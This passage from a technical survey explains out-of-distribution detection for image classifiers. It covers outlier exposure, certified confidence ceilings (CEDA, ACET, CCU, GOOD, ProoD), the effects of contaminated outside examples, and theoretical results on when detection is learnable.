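The best output is a weighted average of the true label probabilities and 1/K. It equals the true probabilities where only task examples occur and 1/K where only outside examples occur. With ten classes and λ = 1, the best confidence is 0.55 for an image that is certainly a cat but is equally common in both parts of the training set. Where neither kind of example occurs, the loss does not depend on the output, so confidence there again depends on the architecture and training procedure.

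### Noise, photographs and worst cases

Hein and colleagues use random noise as outside examples because noise is certain not to belong to the task. They make half of it by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then smooth the results to create larger blotches. Half of every training batch is noise. They call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which uses large collections of real images instead.

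Hein and colleagues also propose a stricter variant, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). For each noise image, ACET searches for the change that makes the network most confident, altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Training then penalises the network's confidence on the image found. The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

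| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst case near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The three networks have almost the same error on familiar photographs, between 8.4% and 8.9%. Training on noise reduces confidence on noise to the minimum and also lowers it on house numbers, which were not in the network's training data. It makes no difference to confidence on photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) or of classrooms. Similarly, for handwritten digits, ACET lowers average confidence on letters only from 0.821 to 0.752. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a structure similar to the familiar ones.

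The ReLU theorem still applies to all three networks. Hein and colleagues had to multiply a typical noise image by 8.1 before the ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The factor was 45.3 for the ACET network, so ACET training had moved the overconfident region farther away without removing it.

### Why a low average is not a ceiling

An average confidence of 0.112, where the minimum is 0.1, still allows 1.5% of the images to have a confidence of 0.9. The average also covers only the images in the test. CEDA's average confidence on noise images is 0.100, but changing each pixel by at most 0.3 can produce images on which its average confidence is 0.985.

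Training on worst cases helps, but how much depends on where one searches for them. Meinke and Hein tested networks by searching around noise images for an input that received higher confidence than the median on familiar images. For networks trained with outlier exposure, the search succeeded around all 200 noise images on each of five datasets. For ACET networks trained on worst cases near real images, it succeeded at most 3.5% of the time. But when they trained ACET on worst cases near noise, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 64.5%, which is surprising because the test also starts from noise. They attribute this to the different shapes of the regions searched in training and testing, which barely overlap. Training limited the change to each pixel, while the test measured distance in a way adapted to how the familiar images vary.

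A search may also fail because it is too weak. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) retested published ACET networks and networks trained with ATOM, a related method that selects difficult outside images. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. ATOM's developers had reported an AUC close to 100% even after worst-case changes to the unfamiliar images. Meinke and colleagues used better searches and, even with smaller permitted changes, reduced it to 14.4% for ATOM's CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images, and to 0.2% for an ACET network trained on CIFAR-100. One difficulty is that these searches follow the slope of the confidence, and a network trained to be flat on outside examples often has no slope to follow, so the search may miss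 high confidence a little farther away.

### A ceiling from two densities

To prove a ceiling, one needs an upper limit on confidence that does not depend on any search. Meinke and Hein obtain one by building the weighted average from the two-part loss into the classifier. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), estimates how common an input is inside the task, p(x|i), and outside it, p(x|o). For M classes, the output is

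p(y|x) = (p(y|x, i) · p(x|i) + (λ/M) · p(x|o)) / (p(x|i) + λ · p(x|o))

where p(y|x, i) is the softmax output of an ordinary network and λ is the assumed ratio of outside to inside inputs. Each density is a mixture of 100 bell curves, whose centres and widths the method learns along with the network.

The proof that confidence falls to 1/M far from the data requires every outside bell curve to be broader than every inside one. Take one inside curve of width 1 and one outside curve of width 2, both centred at zero. At a distance of 4, the inside density is 0.005 times the outside density, so with ten classes and λ = 1, confidence is at most 0.104. If the widths were swapped, the inside density would be about 200 times the outside density, and the limit would be 0.996. Training alone does not keep the outside curves broader, so after each step Meinke and Hein widen any outside curve that is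 less than twice as broad as the broadest inside one.

The same formula gives a ceiling over a whole ball of inputs. Let b be an upper limit on the ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o) within a distance R of some point. To calculate b, one moves every inside centre closer to the point by R and every outside centre farther away by R. No single input is in the worst position relative to all the centres at once, so the result errs on the safe side. Everywhere in the ball, confidence is then at most

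(1/M) · (1 + Mb/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

With M = 10 and λ = 1, the ceiling on confidence is 0.109 for b = 0.01, 0.55 for b = 1 and 0.991 for b = 100. It is therefore useful only where the outside density clearly exceeds the inside density.

Meinke and Hein calculated the largest ball around each noise image in which confidence provably stays below 1.1/M. The balls were large, but none contained a training or test image. Their method increased the error from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. On 5.3% of CIFAR-10's own test photographs, confidence was also below 0.11, almost the same as on noise.

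The method proves little about a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar photographs. A Gaussian mixture can separate photographs from noise, but Meinke and colleagues consider it too weak to separate one kind of photograph from another.

### Limits calculated layer by layer

Bitterwolf and colleagues aim to cap a classifier's confidence around real images with a method called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). It uses interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output for a whole box of inputs at once. If each pixel may change by up to ε, its value lies in a known interval. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Its upper limit uses the top of a pixel's interval where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative, and its lower limit uses the opposite ends. For example, if two pixels both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and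 a unit computes twice the first minus the second, the unit's value lies between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. A ReLU turns any negative limit into zero, and the calculation continues layer by layer to the logits.

These limits are always valid but can be loose, because the calculation treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. If two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the calculated interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

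GOOD uses the final intervals to calculate how far each class's logit can exceed any other's anywhere in the box, which gives an upper limit on confidence. If no logit out of ten can exceed another by more than 1, confidence is at most 0.23. Training lowers this limit on the outside examples, rather than the confidence at single images. The outside examples are 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. Penalising the limit at full strength from the start makes training unstable, so Bitterwolf and colleagues gradually increase both ε and the weight of the outside loss.

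One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, shown to networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for apes. A network trained with outlier exposure classifies it with 15% confidence. After hardly visible changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, the same network is 100% confident that the picture shows a dog. No such change can raise a GOOD network's confidence above 22.7%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise these ceilings over a dataset with a guaranteed AUC, the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than the proven ceiling around a random unfamiliar one. It is zero for ordinary training, outlier exposure and ACET, because nothing rules out a confidence of 1 near the unfamiliar image. GOOD had its best results with house numbers as the task and ε = 0.03, where its guaranteed AUC was between 97.3% and 99.8% on four sets of unfamiliar images. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared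 with 95.5% for ordinary training.

A classifier trained on handwritten digits can have low confidence on other images without a proof that its confidence stays low when those images are altered. Neither GOOD nor the outlier exposure network had trained on letters, but GOOD's average confidence on them was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure. GOOD's guaranteed AUC was only 3.3%. The guarantee had to cover changes of up to ε = 0.3, which leave room for a much larger rise in confidence.

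Each proof covers only one given image and the box around it, so it gives no bound for a new, unfamiliar image until the calculation is run on that image. Low upper bounds on confidence were also observed on image collections not used in training, but no theorem in this work derives this result from a property of the outside examples.

### A separate detector with a proven limit

Interval bound propagation works best on fairly shallow networks, and this limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid the problem with ProoD, which splits the work between two networks. A small one, the detector, estimates the probability p(i|x) that an input belongs to the task. An ordinary classifier of any size supplies the class probabilities p(y|x, i). The combined output is

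p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i|x))

Even if the ordinary classifier assigns probability 1 to one class, the combined model's confidence cannot exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(i|x), where K is the number of classes and p(i|x) is the detector's output. An upper limit on the detector's output over a box of inputs is therefore enough to limit confidence throughout that box. With ten classes and a detector limit of 0.2, confidence cannot exceed 0.28.

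Meinke and colleagues first use interval bound propagation to train the detector to give low values in a box around every outside example. They then freeze the detector and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output. They also require the weights in the detector's last layer to be negative. Far from the data, the ReLU units feeding that layer can only stay constant or grow. If at least one grows, the negative weights push p(i|x) towards zero and confidence towards 1/K, which removes the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts for an ordinary network. At least one unit grew in every case they checked.

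The detector trains on equal numbers of examples from inside and outside the task, so it tends to give low values to images from the task too. Between the two stages, Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to the detector's logit, which weakens the ceilings. For CIFAR-10 they use Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds that an input belongs to the task by about 20. This raises a proven limit of 0.2 on the detector's output to 0.83, and the ceiling on confidence from 0.28 to 0.85. In exchange, accuracy stays close to that of ordinary training, at 94.99% compared with 95.01%.

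The researchers also trained ProoD on larger photographs of nine types of animal, using other pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as outside examples. Accuracy was 97.3%, and the guaranteed AUC was 57.5% for flowers, 65.7% for cars and 67.4% for aircraft. Flowers are harder because many of the animal photographs show insects sitting on flowers.

### Outside images that resemble the task

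CIFAR-100 is the standard hard case for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Both datasets show animals, vehicles and other everyday things, but their classes differ. The table shows Meinke and colleagues' results for this pair, with ε = 0.01. All the methods except ordinary training took their outside examples from OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs. The number after GOOD is the percentage of outside examples on which training enforces the limit over the whole box.

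| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% | 87.4% | 76.7% | 47.1% |
| GOOD, 100% | 87.0% | 67.8% | 48.1% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% |

In fewer than half of all pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar photograph, the familiar one provably gets higher confidence than anything near the unfamiliar one. With CIFAR-100 as the task and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, ProoD's guaranteed AUC falls to 17.3%, and GOOD could not be trained to an accuracy above 25%. In all these tests, Meinke and colleagues' strongest searches came within 1.4 percentage points of ProoD's proven figures, so the weakness lies in the networks themselves and better proofs would hardly help.

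The proof protects a user even less if they accept or reject answers at a fixed threshold. With a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass, the proof for ProoD's CIFAR-10 network can't rule out that 99.9% or more of the unfamiliar images in each of the four unfamiliar sets also pass after a worst-case change.

In GOOD's original CIFAR-10 networks, which used Tiny Images, lowering the ceiling on confidence also lowered confidence on familiar photographs. When the limit was enforced on all outside examples, the average ceiling around CIFAR-100 images was 46.0%. Average confidence on familiar photographs fell to 49.6%, about 40 percentage points below the network's 90.1% accuracy on them. When the limit was enforced on only the easiest 80% of outside examples, average confidence on familiar photographs rose to 64.1%, and the average ceiling rose to 64.4%.

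Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to outside images that show the same classes as the task. They had removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images, but pictures of cats, ships and other CIFAR-10 classes remained. If the network cannot distinguish such a picture from a task example, lowering its confidence on one also lowers it on the other. This is the case in which the best output was 0.55 for an image that is certainly a cat. A stricter training method cannot remove this conflict.

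### Which outside examples to use

Outside examples have to cover many kinds of input, include some that are close to the task, and contain few unnoticed images of the task's own classes. The first two requirements make the third harder to meet, since a broad collection of everyday photographs is likely to contain those classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows in a small experiment that training on a narrow range of outside examples can leave other unfamiliar inputs undetected. The network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "none of these" class. It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes than to the outside ones. The paper also tests outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, using a collection of natural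 photographs as the outside examples. Detection improved on most unfamiliar datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs.

In Meinke and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure helped much more when the outside examples were close to the task. It raised the AUC on CIFAR-100 from 90.0% to 91.1% with OpenImages, and to 96.1% with Tiny Images. But both CIFAR sets were originally drawn from Tiny Images, so the outside examples came from the same source as the test images, which a user facing unknown inputs could not arrange. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter protocol to avoid this kind of advantage. Networks that will face unfamiliar data close to the task may train only on distant outside examples, and networks that will face distant data may train only on close ones.

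If the outside examples come from a different source than the task's own examples, a network may learn to recognise the source, for instance by differences in image quality, without learning what distinguishes the classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the shift between datasets. Drawing both sets of examples from one collection can prevent it. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this with ImageNet, using 100 classes for the task and 800 others for the outside examples. Detection was poor in this setting, with outlier exposure accepting 69.2% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The paper's new method reduced this to 63.6%, but its AUC was 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for outlier exposure.

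Since suitable collections are hard to find, much recent work generates outside examples artificially. *GOOD* (2025), which shares only its name with the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, is one of the methods that use image generators to produce pictures just outside the task. Training the generator on more data does not ensure better examples. In comparisons in *RODEO* (2025), a generator trained on 5 billion items gave worse results than RODEO's own, which was trained on 67 million and produced pictures that were more varied and closer to the task. For street scenes, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) finds that detection depends more on how accurately the artificial objects are annotated than on how many there are.

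None of this gives an engineer a rule to check before training. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that little research examines how the choice of outside examples affects the results. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls sampling varied and representative outside examples a key challenge.

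The effect of task images hidden among the outside examples is easier to measure. In *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) deliberately mixed CIFAR-10 photographs into the outside examples and measured how many images of house numbers passed at the 95% threshold. The share that passed was 2.5% when half of the outside examples were task images, 13.1% when nine in ten were, and 28.4% when 19 in 20 were.

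Detection thus still works with a good deal of contamination, probably because the best output still separates familiar images from outside ones. If half the outside examples are hidden task images, with ten classes and λ = 1, the formula for the best output gives a confidence of 0.70 on a familiar image whose label is certain, compared with 0.10 on a true outside image. But answers on such familiar images are always right, so a confidence of 0.70 leaves a calibration gap of 0.30. Contamination can therefore damage calibration more than the detection figures show.

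Fukuda and Aizawa replace the logarithm in the outside loss with a polynomial that levels off when the network is already very confident, as it usually is on hidden task images. With 19 in 20 outside images contaminated, this cut the share of house numbers that passed from 28.4% to 15.1%. But training then also has little effect on true outside images about which the network is very confident, and those are the images that violate a ceiling on confidence.

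Even a clean and varied set of outside examples can do harm when the inputs in use are unusual versions of the familiar classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10% across the datasets tested. The paper attributes this to the network learning to be uncertain about a large range of images, which carries over to inputs it should still recognise. A classifier that will mostly be used on its own classes in bad weather or poor light may do better without outside examples.

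## Separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers often have no examples resembling the unfamiliar inputs a classifier will meet, so they can train it only on familiar ones. If the classifier could still recognise unfamiliar inputs, it could give them a confidence of 1/K, the lowest possible upper bound. Whether it can recognise them depends on how familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated.

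### What it means to learn detection

Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and U the distribution of unfamiliar ones. In use, a share α of inputs comes from U, so Q = (1 − α)P + αU. The learner receives samples from P only. It chooses a set of inputs to accept as familiar and rejects the rest. Its error is

(1 − α) · Pr(reject a familiar input) + α · Pr(accept an unfamiliar input)

If α = 0.1 and the detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs and accepts 20% of unfamiliar ones, its error is 0.045 + 0.02 = 0.065. A detector that accepts everything has an error of α, which is 0.1 here.

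An assumption about separation shrinks the set of pairs (P, U) that the learner considers possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if there is a number of samples N(ε, δ) that, for every possible pair, is enough to bring the error within ε of the lowest achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner can reach the same accuracy by deciding when to stop drawing samples. The learner must eventually stop, but no single number of samples has to be enough for every pair. For example, a learner that does not know how widely the familiar inputs are spread may need to see some before it can tell how many it needs.

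### Overlap and limited hypothesis classes

Detection is hardest when the same input can come from either source. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no learner succeeds on all pairs (P, U) if its hypothesis class offers any real choice between accepting and rejecting. Their proof needs only one input x, which both P and U always produce. Accepting x gives an error of α and rejecting it gives an error of 1 − α, so the better choice depends on α. The training samples all equal x, so they carry no information about α. A learner that accepts x has an error of 0.9 when α = 0.9, while rejecting x would give an error of 0.1. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that knowing α lets a learner handle some cases of overlap, though its error cannot fall to zero.

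Even without overlap, a limited hypothesis class can create the same dilemma. Suppose the detector must accept a single interval of a line. Familiar inputs are 1 or 3, equally often, and unfamiliar inputs are always 2. Any interval that contains both 1 and 3 also contains 2. Accepting everything from 1 to 3 gives an error rate of α, while accepting only 1 gives (1 − α)/2. The first choice is better when α is below one third and the second when α is above it, but again α cannot be learned from the samples.

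Fang and colleagues show that this happens for every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, under the mild conditions that its rules can accept arbitrarily many inputs and that for each input at least one rule rejects it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of acceptance and rejection. For intervals it is 2. By Sauer's lemma, a counting result, there is some pattern of both acceptances and rejections that the class cannot produce on a larger set. Suppose P produces the inputs that this missing pattern accepts, and U those that it rejects. No rule in the class classifies all of these inputs correctly, and the best compromise depends on α or on how U divides its probability among its inputs. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, a finite VC dimension is what makes learning possible.

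A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, has a finite VC dimension once its size is fixed, so the theorem applies to it whenever there are infinitely many possible inputs. If there are finitely many, a large enough network can produce every pattern, and the learner can accept exactly the inputs it has seen. Because familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, none of the accepted inputs is unfamiliar, and with enough samples they include almost everything that P produces. Fang and colleagues conclude that, for non-overlapping inputs, a suitable network size exists if and only if the input space is finite.

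The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but a detector can see only a tiny fraction of them. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^7398 different photographs. A detector that accepted only photographs it had already seen would reject practically every new picture of a cat.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

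Garov and Chaudhuri remove the limit on the hypothesis class and let the detector accept any set of inputs. They show by counterexample that it is then not enough for P and U to have disjoint supports, meaning that no input belongs to the support of both.

1. In the first pair, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar inputs are always 2.
2. In each alternative pair, familiar inputs avoid a short interval of length η between 0 and 1, and the missing probability η sits at the point 3 instead. Unfamiliar inputs all equal one value y inside the interval.
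3. If the first pair is the true one, M samples all miss a given interval with probability (1 − η)^M. For 1,000 samples and η equal to one millionth, this is 99.9%. A training set that misses the interval could equally have come from the alternative pair.
4. Let λ be the learner's largest expected error on any pair. If it accepts y with probability q, its error on the alternative pair is at least αq. Therefore q can be at most λ/α, apart from a term that vanishes as η shrinks.
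5. This holds for every y between 0 and 1, so on the first pair the learner accepts on average at most a share λ/α of the familiar inputs. Hence λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which simplifies to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

For α = 0.1, the error on some pair is at least 0.09, barely below the 0.1 of a detector that accepts everything. More samples do not help, because the interval can always be made shorter. Letting the learner decide when to stop does not help either, because on the first pair it almost certainly stops within some number M of samples.

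Each of these pairs has a perfect detector, which accepts everything except one point. The class of such detectors has a VC dimension of 1, so the example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a class of finite VC dimension is enough if it contains a good detector for every pair.

### Accepting only what cannot be unfamiliar

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a procedure that accepts an input only if it lies outside the support of U for every candidate pair (P, U) that could have produced the samples. As long as the true pair is among the candidates, the procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input, so its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs.

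A learner has familiar samples at 0, 0.8 and 2.5 on a line. If it assumes only that the supports are disjoint, any other number could be unfamiliar, so the procedure accepts just these three points. If it also assumes that every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ = 1 from every familiar one, then there are no unfamiliar inputs from −1 to 1, from −0.2 to 1.8, or from 1.5 to 3.5. These intervals overlap, so the procedure accepts everything from −1 to 3.5. It would reject a familiar input at 4, but another sample at 3.2 would extend the accepted interval to 4.2.

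The same idea appears in an older theory of learning from positive examples only, which *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) connects to OOD detection. There the learner knows a class of candidate regions, one of which is the familiar region, and accepts only the inputs that lie in every candidate containing all the samples. This succeeds exactly when the intersections of candidates have a finite VC dimension. Axis-aligned rectangles meet this condition because their intersections are also axis-aligned rectangles, but half-planes do not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. If the learner must return one of the candidates and may not use randomness, the usual axioms of mathematics do not settle what is learnable, according to *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026).

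### How many samples a gap requires

With a gap of τ, the procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input, however many samples it has. More samples only reduce the share of familiar inputs that it rejects. Garov and Chaudhuri bound the number of samples by covering the familiar region with small cubes, assuming that the inputs have n dimensions and that no two familiar inputs are farther apart than R.

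1. A ball of radius R around any familiar input contains all the others. Divide it into cubes with sides of τ/√n. The diagonal of such a cube is τ, so one sample anywhere in a cube is enough for the procedure to accept the whole cube.
2. The number of cubes, M, is less than (2√n · R/τ)^n.
3. Set aside the cubes that have a probability below ε/M under P. Together they contain less than ε of the familiar inputs.
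4. For each remaining cube, N samples all miss it with probability at most exp(−εN/M). The probability that they miss at least one such cube is therefore at most M · exp(−εN/M).
5. This is no more than δ if N is at least (M/ε) · ln(M/δ).

The table uses R = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Dimensions | Cubes | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 800 | 155,000 |
| 3 | 42,000 | 11 million |
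| 10 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^20 |

These numbers are loose upper bounds, but Garov and Chaudhuri also show that rapid growth is unavoidable in general. Their argument uses 3N points that are more than τ apart. A random 2N of them are the familiar inputs, all equally likely, and the other N are the unfamiliar ones. After N samples, the learner has seen at most half of the familiar points and cannot tell the rest from the unfamiliar ones. Its loss is α if it accepts all the unseen points and at least (1 − α)/2 if it rejects them all. In ten dimensions, with the same R and τ, at least 5^10 such points (almost ten million) fit into the familiar region, so even three million samples are too few for some pairs.

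If R has no upper limit, any number of such points can fit, so a gap alone does not make detection uniformly learnable. Detection is still non-uniformly learnable because the learner can first estimate the spread. For ε = δ = 0.05, Garov and Chaudhuri's method draws 148 samples and takes the smallest ball centered on the first sample that contains all the others. With probability at least 97.5%, this ball contains at least 97.5% of the familiar distribution, and the learner can use the ball's radius in place of R.

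Real data may need fewer samples than the table suggests, because only cubes that contain familiar inputs matter. If photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, far fewer cubes contain them.

### Smooth densities and convex regions

A fixed gap rules out unfamiliar inputs that come arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a smooth density can replace it, as long as the supports are still disjoint. A density f is Hölder continuous if, for known constants C and γ,

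|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

so it cannot change too much over a short distance. Suppose the familiar density satisfies this with C = γ = 1. It is zero at every unfamiliar input, so within a distance of 0.1 of one it is at most 0.1. Anywhere the familiar density exceeds 0.1, the nearest unfamiliar input must be more than 0.1 away. The learner can therefore divide the space into cubes and accept those that contain enough samples. The condition excludes the earlier counterexample, in which the density drops from 1 to 0 and returns to 1 within a millionth of a unit.

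If the unfamiliar density is smooth instead of the familiar one, little unfamiliar probability lies close to any familiar input, so the learner can accept every sufficiently small cube that contains a sample.

Smoothness of the density of familiar inputs is a condition on P alone, but engineers cannot confirm it from a finite dataset because they cannot detect a dip in the density that is narrower than the spacing between samples.

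Another possible assumption is that the familiar region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The procedure then accepts the region enclosed by the samples, which for 0, 0.8 and 2.5 is the interval from 0 to 2.5. This works on a line but can fail in two dimensions. Suppose 99% of familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc and 1% lie inside it. The samples on the edge form the corners of a polygon, which touches the edge only at those corners. However many samples there are, the polygon contains at most 1% of the familiar distribution.

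If P must also have a density, the edge has zero probability, and detection becomes non-uniformly learnable. It is still not uniformly learnable, because P can concentrate its probability in an arbitrarily thin ring. The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's results for two or more dimensions.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
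| Gap of more than τ | Yes | Only with a known limit on the diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and P or U has a Hölder density | Yes | Only with a known limit on the diameter |
| Disjoint supports, convex familiar region | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, convex familiar region, P has a density | Yes | No, even with a limit on the diameter |

### From detection to a ceiling on confidence

A detector can be used to cap a classifier's confidence. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector accepts. On A, the classifier outputs its usual probabilities. Everywhere else it outputs 1/K for each class, even if the underlying network is a ReLU network that would have given one class a probability near 1. If the gap actually exceeds τ, the cautious procedure accepts no unfamiliar inputs, so confidence is 1/K on all of them.

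This ceiling holds for every training set, with no failure probability δ and no minimum number of samples. It holds even with a single training example, when A is one ball of radius τ, but the classifier is then useless because it treats almost every familiar input as unfamiliar.

The number of samples determines how many familiar inputs lose confidence because of the ceiling. Suppose a ten-class classifier is right on 95% of familiar inputs, with a matching confidence of 0.95, and A leaves out 5% of all familiar inputs. If the classifier still names its original class for the rejected inputs, its accuracy stays the same, but its confidence on them drops to 0.1. If it is as accurate on these inputs as on the rest, their calibration gap is 0.85, which adds 0.0425 to the expected calibration error on familiar data.

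If the density is smooth, with no gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the upper bound on confidence is weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the detector accepts at most a share ε of unfamiliar inputs, but the classifier can assign any confidence to the accepted inputs. Neither version bounds the calibration gap if inputs from U belong to known classes. For example, a classifier might assign a confidence of 1/K to a stop sign photographed at night, even though it would have recognised the sign every time.

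Garov and Chaudhuri prove that combining a good detector with a good classifier in this way works when the supports are disjoint. When the supports overlap, the combination can do worse than rejecting every input. Suppose two equally common classes and the unfamiliar inputs all follow the same distribution, and α = 0.4. The best detector accepts everything, because 60% of inputs are familiar. The classifier can only guess between the two classes, so the combined error is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for rejecting everything.

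The gap is a condition on P and U together. In the general form of a guarantee, it restricts the permitted shifts S(P) to those whose unfamiliar inputs are all more than τ away from the familiar ones. Conditions on the training distribution alone, such as a limited diameter, affect how many samples are needed to keep the cost low, but they do not produce the ceiling.

### Whether anyone can know the gap

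The main objection to this guarantee is that the training data can't verify τ, because τ concerns inputs nobody has seen. The samples 0, 0.8 and 2.5 are consistent with unfamiliar inputs occurring at 1.6, but also with none occurring within a hundred units. If they do occur at 1.6, the procedure with τ = 1 accepts them and the ceiling fails. With τ = 0.5, the procedure accepts only the intervals from −0.5 to 1.3 and from 2 to 3, so it rejects 1.6. But halving τ multiplies the bound on the number of cubes by 2^n, or 1,024 in ten dimensions. No detector avoids the problem altogether. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is an unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing.

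Garov and Chaudhuri reply that a gap is plausible when familiar and unfamiliar data differ in their classes or style, and that many successful methods and popular benchmarks rely on one. They suggest that practical tests are easier than the theoretical setting because no adversary picks the worst pair, but concede that their results do not fully explain the practical success. Fang and colleagues give handwritten digits and photographs of objects as an example of data separated by a gap. They add that if the input space is also closed and bounded, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds given enough data. They describe CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a harder case, in which the data may overlap and the theory remains an open question.

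Benchmark results are compatible with this picture but do not establish a gap. One method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUC of 97.2%, and from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 91.8%. For CIFAR-100, this means the method puts about one in twelve pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order. These figures are averages over collected images, whereas τ is a minimum over every unfamiliar input that could occur.

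The reply is stronger for feature spaces, where a detector compares the values in a network's hidden layer instead of raw pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri expect a suitably trained network to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs there. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that there are feature spaces in which the unfamiliar inputs are evenly spread, and that detection based on the density of familiar inputs is optimal in those spaces. But choosing such a space requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs, which the engineer lacks.

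Features can also discard the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs by their ears, a fox may get the same features as a dog, and no distance between features will then separate them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that for any detector that reduces each input to a single number, except in degenerate cases, some unfamiliar distributions produce exactly the same distribution of that number as the familiar one. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail when the features come from a training objective that is independent of the labels defining the familiar classes, for example when the features describe only the background of a photograph and the labels concern the animal in front. When features lose the difference in this way, familiar and unfamiliar inputs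 overlap, and Pearce and colleagues attribute failures of softmax confidence mainly to this overlap.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, replace the gap with a different assumption. Besides the familiar examples, their learner has unlabelled samples from a reference distribution D. For every set S of inputs, the probability of S in use must be at most

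(1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q)

for known constants σ and q. With σ = 0.5 and q = 1, a set that has a probability of 0.001 under D can have at most 0.002 in use. Unfamiliar inputs therefore cannot all sit at a single point to which D gives no probability, as they do in the counterexample to disjoint supports. Lee and colleagues prove that every class of candidate regions with a finite VC dimension then becomes learnable, including half-planes. For q = 1, the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by (εσ)².

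The assumption holds with σ = 0.5 even if only half of the reference collection matches the inputs in use and the rest comes from anywhere else. It still depends on the future, since the collection has to cover the inputs the classifier will receive. An engineer can make that coverage more likely by collecting more widely, but can't determine τ from any amount of familiar data.

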